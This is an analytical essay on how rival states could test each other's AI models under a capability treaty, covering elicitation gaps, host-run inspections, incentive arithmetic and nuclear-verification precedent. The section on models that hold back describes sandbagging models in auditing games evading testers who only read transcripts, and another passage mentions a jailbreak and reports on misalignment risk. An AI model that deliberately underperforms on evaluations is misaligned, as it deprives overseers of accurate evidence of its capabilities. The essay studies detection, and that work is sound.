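### One model, two scores

To isolate the effect of better elicitation, suppose that two states, Northland and Southland, have exactly the same model. The numbers here are invented. The two states have agreed not to deploy any model that succeeds at more than 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Southland's testers get the model to succeed at 30% of the tasks, while Northland's better testers get it to succeed at 55%.

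| Arrangement | Northland's model | Southland's model |
|---|---|---|
| Each state tests its own model | 55%, over the limit | 30%, within it |
| Each state tests the other's model | 30%, within it | 55%, over the limit |
| Both use Southland's methods | 30%, within it | 30%, within it |
| Both use Northland's methods | 55%, over the limit | 55%, over the limit |

When each state tests its own model and reports the result honestly, Northland is in breach and Southland isn't. The models are identical, but Northland is better at testing. It could return to compliance next year by testing less thoroughly, and Southland would probably never find out.

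When the states swap testers, the results reverse. Southland's inspectors pass Northland's model, and Northland's inspectors fail Southland's. The swap clears the only state that can get the model to score 55% and accuses the one that can't, even though diplomats would naturally choose it because each side inspects the other on the same terms. Southland's government might well suspect cheating, because its own experts have never seen the model score above 30%. Northland could respond by showing how it got 55%, but Southland could then use the same method.

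If both sides have to use the weaker side's methods, both models pass. The result is accurate about what Southland can get from its own model but wrong about Northland, which knows it can push its own model over the limit. If both sides use the stronger methods, both models fail, but Southland learns techniques that nearly double its model's success rate.

Whether Southland's model is in breach depends on what the limit is for. If the limit is meant to restrict what each owner can do today, the right score for Southland is 30%. If it is meant to restrict what anyone could do with the weights once better methods spread, the right score is 55%. Unless the treaty defined the limit's purpose, both governments would have a reasonable case.

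Suppose that Northland also trains a better model, which succeeds at 45% of the tasks with Southland's methods and 70% with Northland's. (Real methods wouldn't add the same 25 points to every model.) In the mutual inspections, Northland's new model scores 45% and passes, while Southland's old one scores 55% and fails. But when each state uses its own methods on its own model, Northland's succeeds at 70% of the tasks and Southland's at only 30%. The inspections therefore rank the two states in the wrong order, even though neither has lied, hidden a model or broken a rule.

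One state could also have the better models while the other has the better testers. A country that is short of advanced chips has a strong reason to learn how to get more out of smaller models, so the state with weaker models might be better at testing. It would then find more capability in the leader's model than the leader could, and the leader would be the one with grounds to suspect cheating.

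### Equal access is not an equal exchange

Suppose both states open their best models to each other on the same terms. The leader exposes a model its rival can't yet build and risks having it stolen or copied, while the follower exposes one that resembles what the leader had a few months ago. The leader would learn whether the follower is catching up, which is useful, but little about how to make a better model.

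The state with the weaker model has more to gain from reassurance, because its rival's model is more dangerous. It also takes a risk that the leader doesn't, since a thorough test of its own model would show how far behind it is, and a weaker state may prefer its rival to be unsure.

A fixed red line affects the two states at different times. If the leader is six months ahead in hacking, for example, it reaches the line and has to stop, while the follower keeps improving for another six months until it catches up. From the leader's point of view, the agreement has cancelled its lead. The follower has its own complaint if the agreement exempts existing models, because the leader can then keep whatever it built before signing.

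Testing can also delay one state more than the other. If both states hold back every new model for four weeks, the gap between them stays the same. But if only the leader's models are close enough to the capability limit to need a full test, a four-week delay erases almost a quarter of a four-month lead.

### Testing a rival that publishes its weights

The United States already tests Chinese models without needing permission. Roytburg (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is courting the rest of the world with open models. American testers can download these models too.

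In September 2025, CAISI published its evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it had run on its own servers using 19 benchmarks, some of them private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI later judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though less capable than the leading American ones.

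CAISI had DeepSeek's weights, which gave it deeper access than any government tester is publicly known to have had to a closed frontier model. It seems to have used only part of that access. The published results compare the models largely as their makers released them, so they show how good the models were as products but not what a determined attacker could have made them do by retraining them.

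Eric Hartford, who develops open models, objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI had found no backdoor or malicious code and had presented ordinary weaknesses as a security threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, welcomed the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". A department that promotes American products benefits when a Chinese model does badly, while an inspector hoping to catch a violation benefits when the same model does well. Either motive could influence how hard the testers try, so a treaty inspector would need some protection from both.

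Testers also don't need to ask for a version of an open model with safeguards removed. In an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This lack of refusals makes the model easier to test, but also easier to misuse.

Chinese researchers test American models too. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed Chinese and American models for dangers including hacking, biological weapons and self-replication, and concluded that none had crossed its red lines. But Chinese researchers can query closed American models only with the safeguards on, and the companies that run them can read every question. DeepSeek learned nothing from CAISI's tests of its models until CAISI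 chose to publish.

China can run the same tests on American open models that CAISI runs on Chinese ones. But the most capable American models, which a Chinese inspector would most want to examine, are closed. The American advantage is also limited, because CAISI can examine only the models that Chinese companies choose to publish, and a state that wanted to hide a dangerous model would be unlikely to release it.

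### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The 2026 talks between the two countries grew out of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the visit with putting AI issues on a more pragmatic footing. In July, former American officials argued that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. That argument can't have made Chinese officials more willing to admit American testers.

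The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold another round and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their announcements differed slightly on the topic and timing of the next exchange. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said it would be on "super intelligence" and occur "by November 2026", while China's State Council said it would be on AI and occur "in November 2026".

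It isn't clear whether that round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the two sides should discuss next, still had a caption describing the round as scheduled for November. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session, so the round may have consisted only of the leaders' conversation.

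That conversation produced little detail. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said he wouldn't allow strong regulation of AI. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the two governments hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

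The most specific account of what China wanted comes from Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Citing a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, it lists three aims for the November round:

- a shared way to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a serious one
- rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't
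- a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say

Two states would find it very hard to agree on a red line without the shared grading, but nothing on the list would give either side access to the other's models.

Chinese officials also insist on reciprocity. In September a foreign ministry spokesman described the AI talks as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI worldwide, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, used the same phrase at a dinner in New York in November, Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported. Bessent also spoke at the dinner, and a report on ChinaTechNews.com quoted him calling for a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity".

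Both countries can use the word "reciprocity" because neither has said what it would mean for testing. A Chinese negotiator could argue that, since Americans can already examine the weights of Kimi and DeepSeek, reciprocity means opening closed American models. An American could reply that China chose to publish those weights, and that reciprocity means equal access to both countries' closed models, with the American ones accounting for most of the value.

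The American case for a narrow agenda is based on keeping the US lead in AI. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. After Shenzhen, Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. Mistrust and accusations of AI theft are also obstacles to deeper cooperation. The experts in Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) saw more room for cooperation on shared weaknesses, such as cybersecurity, and on managing crises. An incident channel fits that agenda because a warning that a model has escaped need not reveal much about how to build one.

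It's a reasonable argument for starting small, but a weaker one against ever testing each other's models, because the follower's models can be dangerous even if they are a few months behind. The leader also can't be sure of its lead, since the follower may have a model it hasn't published.

### Ways to make the exchange fairer

A neutral tester could apply the same methods to both models and give both governments the results. In the invented example, a neutral team as good as Northland's would find 55% in each model, and neither state would have to show its methods to the other. Such a team would be hard to find, because much of the relevant skill is in American and Chinese laboratories, and the British institute, which has as much experience as any government tester, belongs to a close American ally. A new body could borrow staff and methods from both sides, but the staff would eventually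 go home. The two sides would also disagree about where to put it, since China prefers the United Nations and the Trump administration presumably would not. A neutral tester would also still be handling one model that was much more worth stealing than the other.

An agreed minimum of methods would be easier to arrange. Inspectors would have to use a shared list of tools, training and attempts, and could add their own techniques. Suppose the list was good enough to get a score of 45% from the model that Northland and Southland share. Southland's score for Northland's model would rise from 30% to 45%, which is much closer to the truth but still a pass. Northland's inspectors could still use their private methods and fail Southland's copy. Banning private methods would treat the two sides equally but would discard the best evidence.

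The states could also try to measure the difference between their testers. Both would test the same open model, so neither would have to hand over its own, and compare scores. If Northland got 55% and Southland 30%, they might allow for the difference by lowering the pass mark in Southland's inspections. But both teams would have a reason to score low on purpose. Southland could get a bigger allowance that way, and Northland would want to hide its best techniques. The difference on one model also might not hold for another. Still, the exercise would take little effort and could at least expose a very large gap, so it seems worth trying on harmless tasks.

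Telling inspectors only whether a model is over the limit would make the exchange less lopsided, but it wouldn't help the weaker testers. Southland would be told "within the limit" instead of a score of 30%, and would be just as wrong about its rival.

The remaining option is to compensate the disadvantaged side with a concession on something else. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent. Japan accepted a limit on battleship tonnage that was three-fifths of Britain's or America's, and in return they agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific possessions. The bargain held for over a decade, but Japan came to resent the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

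The AI dialogue began inside trade negotiations, so the two governments have plenty to bargain with. China most obviously lacks chips, but they would help it catch up in AI, and Washington tightened its restrictions three days before the Shenzhen summit. Rare earths, a group of metals whose export China controls, might work better. China could supply more of them in return for access to the more valuable American models, and the metals themselves wouldn't change who was ahead in AI. The leaders should be able to discuss such a trade at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects them to meet again. A trade deal could compensate the state with better models for opening them, but it wouldn't help the state with weaker testers, which would still be relying on scores that were too low.

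## Can the owner run the test while the rival watches?

A state's own experts may know better than any visitor how to get the most out of its models. If they run the test on their own machines, the skill gap between the two sides' testers matters less, and neither side has to reveal much that it wants to keep secret. But the host usually wants a low score. An inspector watching the test has a good chance of catching a host that falsifies its results, but a much smaller chance of catching one that tests badly and reports the results accurately.

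### How a host-run test would work

Before the test, the two sides agree on the danger to test for and the score that exceeds the limit. The host's staff then load the model onto the host's machines, choose the prompts and tools and, if the agreement requires it, fine-tune the model. The inspectors sit in the room and see which tasks the staff run and how each attempt ends. The host logs every attempt, including its settings, the computing power it used and the names of the people on duty. Afterwards, the inspectors read parts of the log, question the staff and choose some attempts for the host to repeat in front of them.

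The weights never leave the building. The inspector brings none of its own elicitation methods, so the host can't copy them. Because the inspector doesn't choose the model's inputs, it can't use the test to search for ones that make the model misbehave. The host mainly reveals what is on the screen, including prompts and tools its specialists have built. It could hide these, but the inspector would then find it harder to judge how good they are.

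### What a weak test is worth

Suppose the host's model really is over the limit. A thorough test would show this, and the host would gain nothing. A weak test would clear the model, which is worth *B* to the host, because it could then deploy the model. If the inspector catches the host under-eliciting, the host loses *P* instead, perhaps through sanctions or the collapse of the agreement. Let *q* be the chance that the inspector catches it. The expected value of a weak test is

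(1 − *q*)*B* − *qP*,

so a weak test pays whenever *q* is less than *B*/(*B* + *P*).

If *B* is 10 and *P* is 40, both invented numbers, the break-even detection rate is 10/50, or 20%. A host that cheats can expect to gain 7.5 if the inspector catches 5% of weak tests, but to lose 5 if the inspector catches 30%.

The obvious remedy for a low *q* is a heavier penalty. Raising *P* to 190 lowers the break-even point to 5%. But inspectors make mistakes too. Let *r* be the chance that they accuse a host whose model is under the limit and whose staff did their best. By taking part, that host can expect (1 − *r*)*B* − *rP*. If *r* is 10% and *P* is 190, this comes to 9 − 19 = −10, and an honest host would do better to refuse the test. To deter cheats without driving honest hosts away, an agreement needs

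*r* < *B*/(*B* + *P*) < *q*.

No penalty, however heavy, can rescue a check that accuses honest hosts as often as it catches dishonest ones. (Nor can the inspector's government pick any penalty it likes. Often the worst it can do is leave the agreement, which hurts it as well.)

### What repeating the runs can catch

Repeating runs is a very effective way to expose false results. Suppose the host makes fifty attempts, fifteen succeed, and it records ten of those successes as failures. If the inspector picks ten of the fifty attempts at random for the host to repeat, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of the falsified attempts will be among them. With five repeats, the chance is about 69%.

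This works only if an honest attempt gives the same result when repeated, and a model's output is partly random. The host therefore has to log the random numbers it used, and even then the chips can introduce small differences. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines ways to control this variation. The inspector also needs proof that the host is running the right model, which calls for secure hardware.

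Now suppose the host runs a weak test but reports the results honestly. It gives the test to a junior team with last year's tools and no fine-tuning, and the model succeeds once in fifty attempts. If the inspector asks the host to repeat all fifty, the model will again succeed once. Repeating the attempts doesn't reveal that the test was weak, so if repeats are the only check, *q* is zero and the host gets all of *B*.

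This can happen without anyone lying, because a minister who would rather not know the answer can leave the best people on other projects. If the host has secretly measured what the model can do, there are records and witnesses for an inspector to find, but there are none if nobody has measured it. In that case the host doesn't know what its own model can do either, but it can still find out after the inspectors leave.

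### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1988 American and Soviet scientists did something very like a host-run test, with nuclear explosions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons (equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT). More than a decade later neither country had ratified it, because they disagreed about how to check compliance.

The United States estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) reports that the State Department put the uncertainty at a factor of two. For a 150-kiloton explosion, 95% of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and a 300-kiloton explosion had a one-in-forty chance of appearing to be within the legal limit of 150 kilotons. Earlier administrations had considered this accurate enough, but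 the Reagan administration disagreed and wanted to take measurements at the test site.

Its preferred method was called CORRTEX. Workers drill a second hole next to the one that will hold the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. For a large test, this hole has to go down about 650 metres and end within about ten metres of the bomb. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Equipment on the surface sends a pulse down the cable every 10 to 90 microseconds, and each pulse bounces back from the point where the cable is crushed. The pulse's return time gives the length of the surviving cable to within about ten centimetres, which shows how far the shock wave has travelled.

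A bigger explosion drives a faster shock wave. If *R* is the distance the wave has travelled in metres, *t* the time in milliseconds and *s* the cube root of the yield in kilotons, the American formula was

*R* = 6.29 × *s* × (*t*/*s*)⁰·⁴⁷⁵.

After one millisecond, the wave should be about 15.1 metres out for a 150-kiloton bomb and about 13.4 metres out for a 75-kiloton bomb. Since halving the yield changes the distance by less than two metres, the surveyors have to know exactly where the cable lies. Lamb estimated that a one-metre error would throw the yield estimate off by about 50 kilotons.

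The two governments agreed at a summit in December 1987 to design a Joint Verification Experiment and signed the detailed agreement in Moscow the following May. By June the United States had 34 technicians at the Soviet site and Soviet scientists were working in Nevada, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August, with scientists from both countries there to measure it and discuss the results (White House statement, Reagan Library, 1988). The second took place on 14 September at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union's own method of tracking a shock wave reportedly used a line of switches that the wave destroyed one after another.

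The host supplied the bomb and set it off, but it had little opportunity to make the yield look smaller. Once a bomb has exploded, the speed of the shock wave depends on the energy released and the surrounding rock, and the host's staff can't slow it by making less effort. To get a false low reading, the host would have to interfere with the set-up beforehand. For example, a very long container around the bomb can distort the shock wave so that the cable registers only part of the yield. The type of rock also affects the estimate. For one small explosion in loose sediment, the formula gave only about 60% of the true yield.

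Lamb's proposed safeguards were limits on the size of the container and the hole, samples of the rock, and observers to watch the host lower the bomb and fill in the hole. Visitors can check all of these by measuring, drilling and watching. Preparing a test usually took eight to ten weeks, and foreign staff would be on site throughout. They could have learned about the bomb's design from the electromagnetic pulse of the explosion. The Americans had built CORRTEX to avoid recording that information.

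After the Semipalatinsk test, the White House said in a statement also held by the Reagan Library that the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and nonintrusive. It had been promoting the method for five years, so it was hardly neutral. But the experiment helped settle the argument, and the two countries ratified the treaty in 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American physicists, according to *Joint Verification Experiment*, a history of cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories.

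Measuring one explosion at the Soviet site also helped with interpreting seismic waves from later ones. Lamb expected the uncertainty of the best seismic methods to fall to a factor of 1.3 once the Americans had calibrated them for the site, about the same as the official estimate for CORRTEX there. A single joint AI test with deep access might similarly show how far scores from ordinary queries understate a model's capability. But the result would perhaps apply only to the model tested, because models change from year to year, unlike the rock under Semipalatinsk.

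A more basic difference is that the treaty limited explosions, so a host that set off a smaller bomb to satisfy the inspectors was obeying it. An agreement on AI would limit what a model can do, and a model that scores badly in front of the inspectors still has all of its ability afterwards.

### Checking how hard the host tried

An AI inspector can't measure a model's worst-case capability directly, so it has to judge the effort behind the score. The simplest way is to set a minimum effort in the agreement, which could specify how many attempts the host must make, how much computing each attempt may use, and how many specialists must work on the test and for how long. The cap on computing matters, as the larger token budgets in hacking tests showed. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that raising the cap even changes how fast the leading models seem to be improving. A minimum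 that was generous when diplomats signed the agreement could therefore be too low two years later.

Staffing rules are harder to enforce. The inspector can ask for the people who built the host's best hacking agents, if it knows who they are. But an expert can attend for a month and contribute nothing, and the log will still record a month of expert time.

Computing records are harder to pad, because chips use electricity whether or not anyone is trying. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of the work its chips have done. Inspectors verify the register, partly by rerunning some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The host then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for it to have broken the rules.

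That argument suits a ban on enormous training runs, but it is much less useful for catching a host that has privately tested its model properly and knows its true capability. The methods that Baker and colleagues examine are for operations that use thousands of advanced chips over several months, whereas Che and colleagues restored deleted knowledge with at most 16 steps of fine-tuning. A job that small would go unnoticed. The records can show that the host spent the promised computing on the test, but not whether it used that computing well.

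### When the model itself holds back

Even if the host's staff do their best, the model may perform below its ability. The best evidence on how well testers can detect this comes from the auditing game with five models, which suggests that an inspector who can only watch would struggle to do so.

Before they were allowed to retrain the models, the testers missed one of the two sandbagging models and accused all three honest ones. In the incentive model's terms, *r* was higher than *q*, so no penalty could have made that check useful. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the whole exercise, with only ten models and one team of testers, was far too small to give real rates. Still, the testers had also missed a sandbagging model in an earlier practice round, when the other team had made only a token effort to fool them.

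AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* summarizes the ten methods that the researchers tried during and after the game. Methods that relied on what the models wrote had very little success. The testers read transcripts of the models at work and used prompts that asked the models to admit to sandbagging, but neither method reliably showed which models were sandbagging. As with Cedar and Oak, only training on the task itself reliably restored the hidden performance.

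An inspector watching a host-run test mostly sees transcripts, the kind of evidence that helped least. But the host can train the model as much as it likes, so the inspector should insist that it train the model on examples of each dangerous task and log the results. This would deal with many models that hold back of their own accord. AISI warns that it may not be feasible for messy, open-ended tasks where a perfect demonstration is hard to write. Breaking into a large, unfamiliar network is surely one of those tasks. The sandbagging in the game was also artificial, and a model that sandbags for its own reasons could be easier or harder to catch.

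An inspector could test the host's team by giving it an open model with a hidden ability, such as one of the password-locked models from earlier experiments, and measuring how much of the ability the team recovers. If the team recovers very little, its methods are probably weak, and the inspector should give its other results less weight. Recovering everything would show that the team can elicit well when it wants to. But the team has a reason to do well on the practice model, and it could hold back on its own country's model because it will know which one it is testing.

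### Evidence from real use

Performance in use can expose under-elicitation that no observer noticed, as when a model fails a hacking test and later breaks into a bank. It can also support a test that was weak on its own. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the way it framed its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

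On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. But by then the model had been out for some time, METR had run its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field of research. METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the company's argument for it.

A rival state can learn from use in this way if the host sells the model to the public, but it learns much less about a model that only the host's security services use. The evidence also arrives only after the host has deployed the model.

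### An outsider with only the developer's evidence

Inspectors in a host-run test would often have to reach a verdict from the host's own documents. METR has done this with a willing company. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models up to mid-July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, in part, that the models probably lacked strong "covert capabilities". It lists as limitations that these capabilities may have been stronger than the company believed and that the models may have recognised tests more often than it thought.

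Three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

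So an outsider can find faults in a developer's case without touching the model, especially with access to nonpublic records. But the reassuring part of the verdict depended on the models' limited capabilities, which a dishonest host would understate. METR had good reason to believe Anthropic, whose models it had been testing independently, but an inspector would have no such experience with a rival's secret model.

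Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only small changes after hearing its comments. In November METR published a more deeply informed assessment, this one of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic did redact it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions but leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers.

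In August Anthropic told the public that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the document called a factor above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Even if nobody cheats, "below 2" and "1.97, perhaps more" can leave a reader with very different impressions. A treaty inspector should therefore see the numbers behind any verdict close to a threshold, and should be able to report to its own government without the host's permission.

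### Asking the people who did the work

Testers can fill gaps in a company's documents by asking questions. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in 2025, it got more non-public evidence from the company in writing and in conversation, and both sides revised their documents as a result. That summer, before the release of GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. METR also used an AI system to read through GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Both checks work well when a company is trying to be helpful, but a hostile host could give convincing but false answers to the checklist.

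Separate interviews are harder to fake, because several people have to tell the same false story. Baker and colleagues say that interviews and whistleblower programmes are relatively simple and have plenty of precedent, and that whistleblowing is ready to use. They are unsure how well either would work, since that depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

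A violation is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is about 10% if five people know and 64% if fifty do. A small group can doctor a log, and a weak test may need no conspirators at all, because the junior team believes, perhaps correctly, that it did its best. The inspector's best hope is a witness elsewhere in the host's laboratories who has seen the same model do much better and knows the official score. The host can remove that hope by keeping the score secret from its own researchers.

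### Counting a weak test against the host

All these checks require the inspector to prove that the host held back, but an agreement could instead require the host to show that it didn't. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume that a state is breaking the rules if it refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that a treaty could make the refusal itself a violation. The same rule could cover weak tests, so that a model doesn't pass if the host skips the required fine-tuning, loses part of the log or won't let the inspector question a member of staff. A treaty should count missing evidence against the host, unlike Anthropic's survey, which counted a missing answer in the company's favour.

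This removes the host's incentive to run a visibly weak test, since such a test no longer earns *B*, and it does so without a heavier penalty. Inspectors' mistakes also do less harm to an honest host. If they wrongly reject its test one time in ten, and the model merely stays uncleared until a better test, the host can expect to gain 9 from taking part. With the heavy penalty, it could expect to lose 10.

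The host might still complain that the inspector will never be satisfied, and an inspector that wanted to delay a rival's best model could keep asking for one more test. To answer the complaint, the inspector would have to say what a good enough test looks like, which it may not want to reveal. The rule also doesn't address a weakness that the inspector can't see. A host that meets every written requirement and answers every question but withholds its best technique would still pass.

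## Should the test procedure be fixed in advance?

Two rival states can agree on every step of a test beforehand, or let the testers choose each step based on the results so far. A fixed protocol gives a result that both sides can check and keeps the inspector on the agreed subject, but it lets the host know what to prepare for. Adaptive testing finds more but reveals the inspector's methods to the host. The best compromise, which no rival states have publicly tried, is probably to fix the rules but not the particular tasks, and to allow a short adaptive phase at the end.

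### Following a script or following a lead

In the imaginary hacking test, a fixed protocol would set out the mock network, the wording of the prompt, the tools, the fifty attempts and the program that checks whether the file has arrived. The host's security staff could read the protocol in advance and object to any step that would explore the model's other abilities. The inspector would know which of its methods the host would see. If the host disputed the result, the two sides could repeat the same steps, provided the host had kept the same model. Charnock and colleagues point out that independent replication requires access to the tested version even after the developer has replaced it.

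An adaptive tester would start by reading the failed attempts. If the model had found the server but kept mistyping one command, the tester might add a line of instruction and try again. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which used two flaws that had at first seemed useless, came from this kind of work, and nobody could have written it into a protocol beforehand. But the host's observers would learn something about testing from each correction. A tester who was free to follow leads could also go beyond the agreed subject and plausibly claim that doing so was part of the job. Another team might also never find the same route to the result.

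The closest thing to international rules on test procedure is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government testing bodies. NAAIMES wants testers to score every model in the same way but accepts that they may need different prompts, because testers learn little about what a model can do from a prompt that doesn't suit it. If two rivals used the same prompt for both their models, they might therefore test one model less well than the other.

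### When friendly governments ran the same tests

The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has run three joint exercises. Two members, Singapore and South Korea, have also run one of their own. These four exercises are the best public evidence of how much scores vary when different governments run what is meant to be the same test.

| Test | What stayed the same | What differed | Result |
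|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 2024 | The model, the questions and the broad method | How software read the answers, and the cap on their length | 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in Britain, 96.4% in the United States |
| Reading comprehension, 2024 | The model and the questions | Prompts | 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore, 82.7 in the United States, out of 100 |
| Hacking, third exercise | Two models and two sets of exercises | One setting at a time, such as the prompt or the tools | Little change from most settings |
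| Office tasks with sensitive data, 2026 | Three models, the scenarios and the scoring rules | Software that each institute built independently | On Singapore's scenarios, one model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs and 35.0% of Korea's |

The 2024 tests were a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the three teams shared their code and logs to find out why their mathematics scores differed. Their programs had extracted the final answer differently and allowed the model different amounts of reasoning. After the teams aligned both, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. If 92% had been a red line, Singapore would at first have passed the model, while Britain and the United States would have failed it.

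On the reading comprehension test, the American team deliberately spent extra time refining its prompts and had the model reason step by step, while the British team used basic instructions. The model scored over nine points higher for the American team. A protocol that fixed the basic instructions in advance would have missed that improvement, even on a test where nobody was hiding anything.

By contrast, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the prompt or removing a tool made surprisingly little difference in hacking tests. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the models ran them from the command line instead. The choice of exercises mattered far more. The better model solved about two-thirds of the easier set but only about a tenth of the harder one. A host that wanted a low score would therefore do better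 to negotiate over the tasks than over the wording of the prompt. The testers tried only a few variations on two models, though, so other changes might matter more.

Singapore and Korea's exercise suggests that even a detailed written agreement leaves room for different results. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, gave AI agents twelve routine jobs, such as handling refunds, that involved private information. The two countries' institutes designed the scenarios together and used the same AI model as the grader, but their results differed even on which agent was the most accurate. Rivals would need to agree on the testing software itself as well as a description of it.

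They would also need to agree on the grading. In the network's second exercise, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, tested the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The AI grader disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, the highest rate for any language. Often a model gave a warning but still helped with the harmful request, and the grader counted the warning as enough. Canadian reviewers also noticed that questions about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* tested nothing in Canada, where the poem is out of copyright. Hacking tasks are easier to grade, because a program can check whether a file has arrived.

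Fixing the test software in advance also locks in its mistakes. One hacking exercise told the models to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this error. A tester free to adapt would correct the name. Under a strict protocol, the error would keep causing failures, and a host that spotted it would have little reason to mention it.

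Participants in the pilot concluded that small differences in method can have a large effect. As a remedy, they discussed preregistration, which means writing down and approving the method before testing starts. NAAIMES now considers this best practice. After the third exercise, Seah and colleagues recommended a few quick trials to find the best settings for each model, and a check that every task is solvable. The two sides can do both under a fixed protocol only if they leave time for trials before they fix it.

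### What China's absence leaves out

China isn't among the ten network members listed in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The United States is a member, but the reports on the second and third exercises don't list it as a participant. China took no part even when the network tested models in Mandarin Chinese; Singapore and Australia ran those tests.

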